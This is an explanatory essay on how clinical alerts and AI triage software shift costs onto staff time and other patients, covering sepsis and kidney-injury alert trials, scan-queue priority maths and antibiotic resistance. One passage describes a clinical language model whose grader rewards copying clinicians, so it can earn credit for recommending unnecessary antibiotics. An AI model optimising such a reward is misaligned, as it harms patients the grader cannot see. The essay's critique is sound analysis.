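The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much work an alert can create. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis, was 12 per cent.

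The number of flagged patients per true case is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, here 1/0.12, or about 8. If a clinician spends ten minutes on each patient (an assumed figure), finding one case would take about 83 minutes. All 6,971 reviews would take about 1,160 hours over ten and a half months, or more than three and a half hours a day.

The usual measures of accuracy leave this time out. The main one that Wong and colleagues used, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. The result was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5, and it would be the same whether a review took a minute or an hour. It also does not depend on how common sepsis is, whereas the workload does:

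PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients that it does not flag. The Michigan counts give a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. On a ward where 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, instead of Michigan's 7 per cent, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 4 per cent and flag about 26 patients for each sepsis case it correctly flags.

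The figure of eight flagged patients per sepsis case also includes cases that doctors had already found. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If those are the patients an alert could have helped, staff would review 38 flagged patients for each one they could help. At ten minutes per review, that would take more than six hours.

A later analysis suggests that the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test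 for infection that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. If these figures measure how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, as is usual, the last is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses to reduce false positives. That would save time, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then miss more. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to help a hospital or its patients.

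### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. According to the company, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

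The new version did better at every site. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, its PPV ranged from 13 to 26 per cent, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. It flagged about four to eight patients for each case it caught. At Michigan the PPV was 13 per cent, hardly more than in 2021, but the model caught 60 per cent of cases instead of 33 per cent. The comparison with 2021 is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

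A count of patients who trigger alerts leaves out repeat alerts. The software recalculates each score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. A repeat alert takes less time to dismiss than a first one, so counting ten minutes for each would be wrong, but every repeat still interrupts a clinician.

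The complaint that the model alerts later than doctors act applies less to the new version. In the cases it caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before anyone ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The study did not examine whether patients did better as a result. Its definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having it. An alert for that patient could be the most useful of all, but the study would count it as a false alarm.

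### What a review costs other patients

Suppose p is the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis that staff have not noticed, b is the benefit of telling them, and c is the loss to other patients from the time a review takes. An alert is worth sending when

p × b > c, or p > c / b

In an invented example, early notice of a missed case gains the patient ten days of healthy life on average. When a nurse spends ten minutes on an alert on a quiet night, the other patients lose a tenth of a day in total, so the alert is worthwhile if p, the chance that it identifies a missed case, is above 1 per cent. On a crowded night they lose half a day, and p has to be above 5 per cent. The Michigan figure of 183 useful flags in 6,971 is 2.6 per cent, which would justify the average alert on the quiet night but not on the crowded one. The patients just above the threshold matter most for deciding where to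 set it, and they are less likely to have sepsis than the average flagged patient.

Few hospitals change the alert threshold with the workload. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its alerts altogether in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses were getting too many. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but the study notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff and beds are short. Such shortages raise c.

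Alerts also compete with one another for clinicians' attention. Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. Suppose a ward's existing alerts flag five patients a day who need urgent action, and staff act in time for three of them (60 per cent). A new alert flags two more such patients a day but also raises many false alarms, and staff now act in time for only 40 per cent of the seven, an average of 2.8 a day. Fewer patients receive timely action than before, although no alert has become less accurate. The team that adds an alert can measure how well that alert works but may never see its effect on how staff respond to the others.

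*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that a children's intensive care unit had more than twice the desirable number of sepsis alerts, often for patients whose nurses and doctors had already identified the illness. In *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention*, researchers attached a short training item for nurses to an alert. The alert fired over 30,000 times, but nurses opened the training only 30 times. They may still have responded to the alert and skipped the training because they were busy.

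Evidence on b is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in 2019, in which the first Epic model led to faster treatment despite its weaknesses. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a randomised test of a septic-shock alert, in which rates on the main measure of early treatment were almost identical, at 39.0 and 38.9 per cent. If an alert doesn't change what staff do, b is zero and the alert isn't worth any review time.

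Results were more favourable for TREWS, a sepsis alert at Johns Hopkins. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, report that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But staff may have been slowest to respond on the busiest shifts, when patients were at greater risk for other reasons, so acting on the alert may not explain the whole difference.

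### Trials of kidney-injury alerts

Alerts for acute kidney injury have had more randomised testing than most clinical alerts. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, the first trial assigned 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania to an alert or usual care and found no difference between the groups in a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death.

Wilson and colleagues then ran the larger trial, with 6,030 patients at six hospitals, between 2018 and 2019. When a patient met the creatinine rule, software randomly assigned them to a pop-up alert or to usual care without one. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of the alert group and 20.9 per cent of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The alert reached a median of seven clinicians per patient.

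The next trial, Li, Wu and colleagues' *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024), gave clinicians advice as well as a warning. It sent messages to clinicians' phones at a hospital in Nanjing, advising them to stop unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys and giving the number of the kidney specialists. Clinicians ordered urine tests for 36 per cent of patients in the alert group and 13 per cent of the others, and fewer patients in the alert group took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Despite these large changes in care, kidney function did not improve. The software had randomised 4,536 patients, but more than half did not meet the trial's criteria, so the researchers analysed only 2,208. This weakens the trial and suggests that many messages were about patients they were not intended for.

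*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled these trials with others, for a total of 13 studies and 41,837 patients. Only six of the studies were randomised.

| | Wilson and colleagues: alert / usual care | Li and colleagues: alert / usual care | Chen and colleagues: risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 8.9% / 8.9% within 14 days | 19.9% / 17.7% in hospital | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) |
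| Dialysis | 3.5% / 3.1% within 14 days | 18.8% / 15.9% in hospital | 1.16 (1.05–1.28) |
| Kidney specialist consulted | 23.8% / 23.9% | 23.4% / 20.5% | 1.45 (1.04–2.02) |
| Intravenous fluids ordered or given | 38.4% / 34.8% within a day | 82.6% / 61.8% within two days | 1.47 (0.86–2.54) |

In the pooled results, alerts led to about 61 more consultations and nine more patients on dialysis per 1,000 patients, with no clear reduction in deaths. If a consultation takes an hour (again an assumed figure), the alerts used about 61 hours of specialists' time per 1,000 patients, which other patients might have needed. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of the dialysis and consultation figures as very low, and the two large trials in the table found no clear rise in either. The extra dialysis is not necessarily a harm, because some patients may have needed it and would not otherwise have received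 it.

The pooled results also show a benefit from alerts, with kidney injury worsening in 9 per cent fewer patients in relative terms, and in 15 per cent fewer when the alert came with recommendations for care. Alerts may therefore be more worth the interruption when they make the expected response clear, although the Nanjing trial did not find this benefit.

### Why did more patients die at two hospitals?

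At the two non-teaching hospitals in the six-hospital trial, 59 of 379 patients (15.6 per cent) in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6 per cent) under usual care. Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would arise only about three times in a thousand if the alert had no effect.

That calculation applies to a comparison chosen in advance, but the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. If an alert had no effect anywhere, 17 independent comparisons would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing at least one result this extreme. The trial had six hospitals and several outcomes to compare. The planned test of whether the alert's effect on deaths varied between hospitals gave a borderline result (P = 0.05).

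At the four teaching hospitals, about 28 fewer people in the alert group died than would have died at the usual-care patients' death rate, while at the non-teaching hospitals about 27 more did. These differences cancel, which is why the overall death rates are the same. Anyone who takes the increase as proof of harm should also consider the decrease as a sign of benefit, although the decrease is well within the range of chance.

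Wilson and colleagues found that kidney patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died at the same rate, 8.6 per cent, two years before the trial. The usual-care group's death rate was therefore probably not low by chance, but the alert group's could still have been high by chance. Differences in the patients' health at the start explain part of the gap. Adjusting for them reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31).

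The researchers next looked for ways the alert might have led to the deaths. They suspected fluid overload, but the patients' fluid orders and oxygen levels did not explain the deaths. Neither did the patients' drugs or the type of clinician who received the alert. Alert fatigue did not explain them either, since the number of other alerts made no difference. With only 92 deaths to analyse, however, these tests could miss a real cause. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that larger hospitals may have safeguards against errors such as wrong drug doses, and that doctors may respond to an alert by doing something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble.

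They also suggest that alerts distracted staff from more important care. The trial's design makes this difficult to detect because the same doctors treated patients in both groups. An alert for one patient could take time from another patient in either group, so the harm would worsen outcomes in both groups and would not show up in the comparison. Distraction could explain the extra deaths in the alert group only if the pop-up drew attention away from more urgent problems in the same patient. Randomising whole wards captures more of the effect on other patients. The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts did this across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

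The alert may therefore have caused harm, but this is not proven. Wilson and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis and warn against blaming hospitals' non-teaching status. They had begun the trial without patients' consent because they assumed an alert posed minimal risk, and they concluded that this assumption had been wrong.

### Designs that take less attention

The simplest way to spare clinicians' attention is to send an alert only when there is something specific to do. After its six-hospital trial, Wilson's team ran another limited to patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that, among more than 5,000 patients, the alerts led doctors to stop more of these drugs, and outcomes were better in one subgroup.

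Suppression rules reduce the number of alerts. The kidney pop-up stayed silent for 48 hours for any clinician who had agreed or disagreed with it. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the revised Epic model for eight hours after each alert would substantially reduce the number of alerts but leave their accuracy low. Accuracy stays low because the rule removes repeats but not the first false alarm. A fixed period of silence can also hide a patient's decline, so a large rise in the score should probably trigger a new alert even during that period.

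A suppression rule can fail because of how its details are designed. In the children's unit, alerts kept firing until a nurse had filled in a form exactly as designed. Routine respiratory treatment set off about 15 per cent of that unit's alerts, so a rule that recognised the treatment might have removed many of these without suppressing alerts for patients who were ill.

Another rule silences alerts for patients who are already receiving treatment. In the 2021 Michigan data, removing the 660 flagged patients with sepsis who got antibiotics in time would reduce reviews per useful alert only from 38 to 34, because most flagged patients never had sepsis. The reduction would be larger if many of the flagged patients without sepsis were also on antibiotics.

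A hospital can instead have someone away from the ward check each alert first. The following figures are invented, apart from the PPV of 12 per cent.

| | Ward reviews every alert | Remote nurse screens first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Remote review, 5 minutes each | None | 500 minutes |
| Patients passed to the ward | 100 | 30 |
| Ward review, 10 minutes each | 1,000 minutes | 300 minutes |
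| Sepsis cases that reach the ward | 12 | 11 |
| Ward time per case | 83 minutes | 27 minutes |

Screening loses one case here and saves 700 minutes on the ward. Total time also falls if the remote nurse needs less than seven minutes per record. Even if total time rose, patients could still be better off, because the remote nurse has nobody waiting at the bedside. The hospital also pays her wages, so a burden that used to fall on other patients now appears in its budget.

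Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care provider, uses a system called the Advance Alert Monitor. Software estimates which patients outside intensive care are likely to deteriorate, and remote nurses review flagged patients' records before contacting hospital staff. Escobar and co-authors reported in 2020 that fewer flagged patients died at hospitals where the system was running than at hospitals that had not yet started it. Other differences between the hospitals could account for some of that gap, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the nurses' review from the effect of the alert.

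Who receives an alert also matters, since a nurse and a doctor who both get it may both stop to deal with it. The SEPTIC trial at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals tested this with a pop-up based on simple signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 patients in four randomised groups, in which the alert went to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, to both or to nobody. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists another 12,284. The trial excluded patients already being treated for sepsis, so it concerns the cases an alert might help.

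The results appear to be unpublished. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists only the protocol as a related publication. The emergency-department trial mainly tests whether alerts shorten the time to treatment. If alerting nurses alone works as well as alerting both nurses and doctors, hospitals could remove the doctors' pop-ups without delaying antibiotics.

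## Priority rules and the patients who wait longer

Software that changes the order in which staff see patients can harm some patients even if it adds no work for staff. If a radiologist reads as many scans a day as before, moving one scan forward in the queue moves others back. A hospital that counts only the emergencies it found sooner will not notice that other patients waited longer.

Scan-reading software is the clearest example of a priority rule that makes some patients wait longer. A program checks each new scan for signs of one emergency, such as a bleed in the brain, and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 87 such programs, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).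 That paper, by FDA researchers, extends an earlier agency model described in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). The earlier model rates a program by how much sooner radiologists read the scans of patients with the target disease, so it omits the delay to everyone else. The 2025 version includes delays to patients with other diseases.

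### One reader and two queues

In this invented example, scans arrive at random times at an average rate of λ = 4 an hour, and one radiologist can read μ = 5 an hour, taking 12 minutes each on average. The fraction of time the radiologist is busy is ρ = λ/μ = 0.8. A queue still forms because scans sometimes arrive close together and some take much longer than 12 minutes to read.

A new scan first waits for the radiologist to finish the one in hand. The model assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, under which a scan in progress always has 12 minutes left on average. The radiologist is idle a fifth of the time, so the average delay from this cause is

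W₀ = ρ/μ = 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 minutes

The new scan then waits for the scans ahead of it. If the radiologist takes scans in order of arrival, the average wait is

W = W₀ / (1 − ρ) = 9.6 / 0.2 = 48 minutes

Now suppose that software flags a share q of the scans and the radiologist reads those first. The priority is non-preemptive, meaning that the radiologist finishes the scan in hand before turning to a flagged one. Flagged scans take up a share ρ₊ = qρ of the radiologist's time. The average waits for flagged scans (W₊) and the rest (W₋) are

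W₊ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₊)

W₋ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ))

If the software flags 20 per cent of scans, ρ₊ is 0.16. Flagged scans then wait 9.6/0.84, or about 11 minutes, and the others wait 9.6/(0.84 × 0.2), or about 57 minutes. The average over all scans is still 48 minutes (0.2 × 11.4 + 0.8 × 57.1). Each flagged patient waits about 37 minutes less and each unflagged patient waits about nine minutes more, but there are four times as many unflagged patients.

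The average wait stays the same however many scans the software flags, provided that flagged scans take as long to read as the rest and the software does not change the radiologist's speed. Software that put scans that are quick to read first would reduce the average wait, as Thompson and colleagues note, but triage software prioritizes scans by suspected disease. If the radiologist interrupts the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives, the wait becomes about 2 minutes for flagged scans and 59 minutes for the rest, and the average is still 48 minutes.

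The effect of priority depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. The ratio of the two waits, W₋/W₊, equals 1/(1 − ρ), which is 5 in the example. On a quiet shift with 1.5 scans an hour, scans would wait about 5 minutes without priority. With priority, flagged scans would wait about 4 minutes and the others about 5.5, so the software would make little difference.

### What a missed emergency costs

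Software misses some emergencies, and those patients wait in the slow queue. If Se is the software's sensitivity, the average wait of an emergency is

W_E = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

The table continues the example, with invented sensitivities of 90 per cent when the software flags a fifth of scans and 95 per cent when a lower threshold makes it flag two-fifths.

| Average wait in minutes | No priority | 20% flagged | 40% flagged |
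|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | – | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Unflagged scans, including missed emergencies | – | 57.1 | 70.6 |
| All emergencies | 48 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| All scans | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Lowering the threshold halves the number of missed emergencies, but emergencies wait slightly longer on average. The extra flagged scans delay one another, and each emergency that the software still misses waits 13 minutes longer than before. At the lower threshold, the software would have to catch about 97 per cent of emergencies to match the 16-minute average. In the FDA models, too, lowering the threshold at first saves more time for patients with the target disease, then saves less as false alarms fill the fast queue.

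Thompson and colleagues estimate how waiting times affect health using figures from stroke trials, in which 3.9 per cent more patients ended up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they were treated. If that relation is linear and earlier reading leads to equally early treatment, flagging 100 stroke patients in the example spares nine or ten of them some disability. Among 100 stroke patients the software misses, two or three do worse than they would have without it, because they wait 57 minutes instead of 48.

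Emergency patients still wait less on average as long as the software flags a larger share of their scans than of all scans. Any program that picks out emergencies better than chance meets this condition, so a hospital learns little from a shorter average wait for these patients.

### Emergencies that the software does not look for

Most programs look for one disease, but the queue contains patients with many. In Mastrianni and colleagues' first scenario, one radiologist reads brain scans from patients with two kinds of stroke. Software flags suspected blockages of a large artery but not subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. They set the software's accuracy to the average of 12 cleared products, the reading time to 30 minutes and ρ to 0.8.

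With those settings, the formulas above give an average saving of about 87 minutes for patients with a blocked artery and an average delay of about 6 minutes for patients with a bleed. There are about four times as many patients with bleeds, so for each patient who gains 87 minutes, they lose about 23 minutes in total. Patients with neither condition bear the rest of the delay. This looks like a good trade, unless delay harms patients with bleeds much more than it harms those with a blocked artery.

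A later, more worrying scenario adds a second program, for subdural haemorrhage, and a third disease, subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that neither program is designed to detect. For illustration, Mastrianni and colleagues rank this third disease as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage. The two programs together flag about 23 per cent of scans, and patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 20 minutes longer than they would without software. Patients with a less urgent bleed now go ahead of those with a more urgent one because software is available for the less urgent disease.

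Ranking the flags by urgency helps patients with the most urgent of the flagged diseases, but the delay for patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage stays roughly the same because their scans are still mostly unflagged. A less accurate second program would shorten their wait, because it would flag more of their scans by mistake. Someone who tested each program only on its own target disease would find that both worked, but would miss the delay for patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage.

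These results come from a model, and no hospital has yet supplied the data to check the version with several programs. The software has been available in FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* since May 2026, so a hospital can enter its own arrival rates and mix of diseases before it buys a program.

### Time saved in a real hospital

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) provides a real test of the single-program model. It analysed 11,252 chest scans taken at one academic hospital before and after the hospital installed software that flags blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 69 to 47 minutes, a reduction of 22 minutes (95 per cent interval 6 to 39). At night and at weekends, when fewer scans arrived,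 the reduction was 3 minutes and could easily be due to chance.

The model predicted savings of 30 and 2 minutes, which agree well with the observed savings. However, the prediction assumes three radiologists. The records did not show how many were available, and staff recalled three or four. With four, the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

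The study did not measure how much longer other patients waited. The added wait was probably small, because only 0.3 per cent of the examinations these radiologists read showed clots, and the software's stated accuracy implies that it flagged about one examination in 200. The time gained by flagged patients comes to less than half a minute for each of the other patients in the queue. A delay of that size is harmless to nearly everyone, and no study would detect it, but the delay grows with each new program that a hospital adds to the same list.

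The gain seems to come from reordering scans, not from the warning itself. Health Imaging describes a test at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center of software that looks for brain bleeds. Pop-up notices had no effect on waits, but moving scans up the list reduced them from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per examination.

### Response teams and intensive-care beds

The same reasoning applies to other services with a fixed capacity. A rapid response team goes to ward patients who are getting worse. *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality among patients* describes the team as doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists with intensive-care training. Unless the hospital hires extra people for the team, each call takes its members away from patients in intensive care, and a second ward that calls at the same time has to wait.

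A scan takes about as long to read at noon as at one o'clock, but a patient who reaches intensive care early may need less time there. Suppose an alert leads doctors to transfer a patient 12 hours sooner. If the patient still leaves the unit at the same time, they use 12 extra hours of a bed that someone in the emergency department may need. If early treatment lets the patient leave more than 12 hours earlier, the transfer frees capacity and both patients gain. A study of early transfer therefore has to record total time in intensive care as well as survival, and follow the patients who were waiting for the bed.

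When beds are full, ranking patients by risk can also give a bed to someone who gains little from it. For example, one patient's risk of death might be 40 per cent on the ward and 38 per cent in intensive care, while another's is 15 per cent and 5 per cent. An alert based on risk puts the first patient ahead, although the second gains five times as much from the bed. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated 500 patients who competed for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. Allocation by expected benefit did 18 to 25 per cent better than allocation by a risk threshold. However, the simulation scored both rules on largely the same benefit that the expected-benefit rule was built to maximise, so the result is weak evidence of how that rule would perform in a hospital that has to estimate benefit from records. The difficulties with the UK liver score, which relies on such an estimate,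 show how hard benefit is to estimate.

### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score in Epic's health records that estimates whether a hospital patient is about to get worse. In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, announced the results of a study of the index published in *NEJM AI*. At 11 hospitals, software notified the rapid response team directly when a patient's score reached the highest-risk threshold. The share of high-risk stays in which the team was activated rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent, and mortality in this group fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent. Mortality among patients just below the threshold did not change after adjustment for differences between the study periods.

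Per 1,000 high-risk stays, that is 122 more stays with a team call and 45 fewer deaths. If the extra calls alone had caused the whole drop in deaths, more than one in three of them would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. The notifications may also have brought the team sooner to patients who would have had a call anyway, as the hospitals intended. The patients and their care may also have changed between the two periods for other reasons.

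The patients just below the alert's threshold help address this last doubt. They were nearly as ill and stayed in the same hospitals, but did not trigger the alert. If better staffing or a milder winter had reduced deaths generally, their mortality should have fallen too. It did not, which is a reason to credit the alert with at least part of the improvement.

They are much less informative about spillover from the flagged patients. If the extra calls had taken staff away from these patients on a large scale, their mortality might have risen, so the result counts against a large harm to this group. But a before-and-after comparison shows only the sum of two changes:

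observed change = change that would have happened anyway + spillover

A general improvement of one percentage point would also cancel out a one-point harm from spillover. And because "no adjusted change" describes an estimate with a margin of error, there could be a small harm even without an offsetting improvement.

The patients just below the threshold may also be the wrong people to check, because nurses already watch them closely and some may have benefited from a team that was on the ward more often. Harm is most likely among patients in intensive care whose doctor or nurse has left to answer a call, and people in the emergency department waiting for a bed. If there were 20,000 other stays for every 1,000 high-risk ones (an invented figure), 45 extra deaths among those 20,000 would cancel the whole benefit. Yet they would raise mortality in that group by only about 0.2 percentage points,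 which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between years.

### Comparisons that count the harm as a benefit

Spillover can go unnoticed, and if it harms the comparison group, it also makes the alert look better than it is. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the same index. They compared patients on either side of the alert threshold, who should otherwise be alike, and found that the risk of a team activation, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. But if nurses gave more time to patients just above the threshold and less to those just below, the gap between the groups would widen, and the alert's estimated benefit would include the harm to patients below the threshold.

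Fewer team activations counted as a success in that study, whereas the New Jersey hospitals wanted more. An activation can mean that staff found a problem early or failed to prevent one, and either way it takes up the team's time. The number of activations is a poor measure of an alert unless it is reported with deaths and the team's workload.

The risk that patients miss out on care is greater when staff choose whom to see. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a program flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions, and staff reassessed or treated 48 per cent of the flagged patients within a day. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06 per cent of the flagged patients whom staff acted on and 2.07 per cent of those they did not. On a busy ward, the second group could include patients who were not reassessed or treated because staff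 were with the first group.

Randomising whole wards, as the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts did, avoids part of the problem. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of this kind in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. The alert drew on nurses' notes, and mortality was 0.55 per cent in the units that had it, compared with 0.95 per cent in the others. This is good evidence against serious harm to other patients on the same unit. It does not show whether the alert affects patients on other units, because units with and without it may call on the same response team.

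A hospital-wide death rate covers all patients, including those whom the threshold comparisons leave out. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* (2011) reports that deaths fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges after one hospital set up its team, even though its later patients were sicker on average. The second figure includes any deaths in intensive care while staff were out on calls. However, this comparison cannot separate the team's effect from other changes over the same years.

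### When priority is still right

Because priority moves waiting time from one group to another, its value depends on how much harm a minute of waiting does to each. Let c₊ be the average harm per minute to flagged patients and c₋ the harm to the others. If these are constant, the gain from priority, averaged over all scans, is

q × (W − W₊) × (c₊ − c₋)

In the example, q × (W − W₊) is about 7.3 minutes per scan. The gain is positive whenever delay harms flagged patients more than the rest. False alarms reduce the gain. If 5 per cent of scans are emergencies and the software catches 90 per cent of them while flagging a fifth of all scans, fewer than a quarter of flagged patients have an emergency, and the others move ahead for no medical reason.

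A small loss of speed makes the test much stricter. Suppose checking flags slows the radiologist from 5 scans an hour to 4.9, about 15 seconds per scan. The average wait over all scans rises from 48 to 54 minutes. Emergencies still wait only 17 minutes on average, but priority now reduces total harm only if a minute's delay hurts an emergency patient at least five times as much as it hurts another patient.

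A stroke from a blocked artery, like many other emergencies, would pass that test against a routine follow-up scan. The case for priority is weak when the queue is full of other urgent conditions, as in the scenario with the unflagged brain bleed. It is also weaker when each extra minute does more harm the longer a patient has waited, because the rule adds minutes for patients who have already waited longest. A hospital can limit that harm by moving any scan to the front once it has waited a set time, though this would delay some flagged patients.

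A hospital can also add capacity. In the example, raising the radiologist's reading rate by 3 per cent, to 5.15 scans an hour, would bring the wait for unflagged scans back to 48 minutes, and flagged scans would still wait only 11 minutes. A hospital that includes the extra reading hours in the price of the software covers the cost of preventing the delay, rather than leaving patients with unflagged scans to wait longer.

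## Antibiotic prescribing and infections in other patients

An antibiotic can harm someone who comes to the hospital months later and never meets the patient who took it. Every course kills susceptible bacteria in the gut and on the skin as well as at the site of infection, which leaves more room for resistant ones. The patient can then pass these resistant bacteria to other people through hands, surfaces and shared toilets. Antibiotics also kill the gut bacteria that normally hold back *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes diarrhoea that can be fatal. Its spores survive on surfaces for months and can infect the next person to use the room.

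Software that learns from one patient's record at a time cannot account for a prescription's effects on other patients. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions about hospital patients, such as which drug to start or stop. A second model, with access to the record of the rest of the patient's stay, graded each answer against what the clinicians did next. An infection in another patient is in a different record, so it cannot lower the grade. If the clinicians gave an unnecessary antibiotic, recommending the same drug can even earn credit. The system now helps draft thousands of notes a day at a public hospital.

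### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide on an antibiotic before they know whether the patient has a bacterial infection. Let p be the probability of infection, B the net benefit of treating a patient who is infected, and H the harm of treating one who is not, such as an allergic reaction. E is the expected cost of one course to other people, which arises whether or not the patient was infected. Treatment does more good than harm if

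pB − (1 − p)H − E > 0

which rearranges to

p > (H + E) / (B + H)

In this invented example, B is 10 days of healthy life and H is 1 day. If E is zero, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 per cent. If E is 1 day, the threshold rises to 2/11, or 18 per cent.

If 1,000 patients each have a 12 per cent chance of infection, treating them all gains 1,200 days for the 120 who are infected, while the other 880 lose 880 days. Together the patients gain 320 days, so a system that leaves out E would treat them. But other people lose 1,000 days, so the overall loss is 680 days.

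A reward based only on survival, like the AI Clinician's, would lower the threshold further. Such a reward omits E and most of H, since few side effects of antibiotics are fatal. If both were zero, the threshold would be zero, and the system would treat anyone with any chance of infection.

Counting E makes little difference for the sickest patients. If B is 100 days, as it might be in septic shock, an E of 1 raises the threshold only from 1 to 2 per cent. Most of the courses that a system should withhold are for mild illness, where waiting a day for a test result does the patient little harm.

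### How large is the cost to other people?

E is the expected number of additional infections in other people multiplied by the harm each one causes. Both figures are uncertain, and nobody can observe E for a single course. The table continues the invented example, with a loss of 20 days for each additional infection.

| Additional infections in other people | E (days per course) | Treatment threshold |
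|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% |
| 1 per 200 courses | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 per 20 courses | 1 | 18% |
| 3 per 20 courses | 3 | 36% |

Leaving E out because it is uncertain amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Because the threshold rises in proportion to E, a hospital that is unsure can use the average of the values it considers plausible. If 0.1 and 3 seem equally likely, the average is 1.55 and the threshold is 23 per cent. Most of that average comes from the higher value, so a small chance of serious harm to others can justify a noticeably stricter rule.

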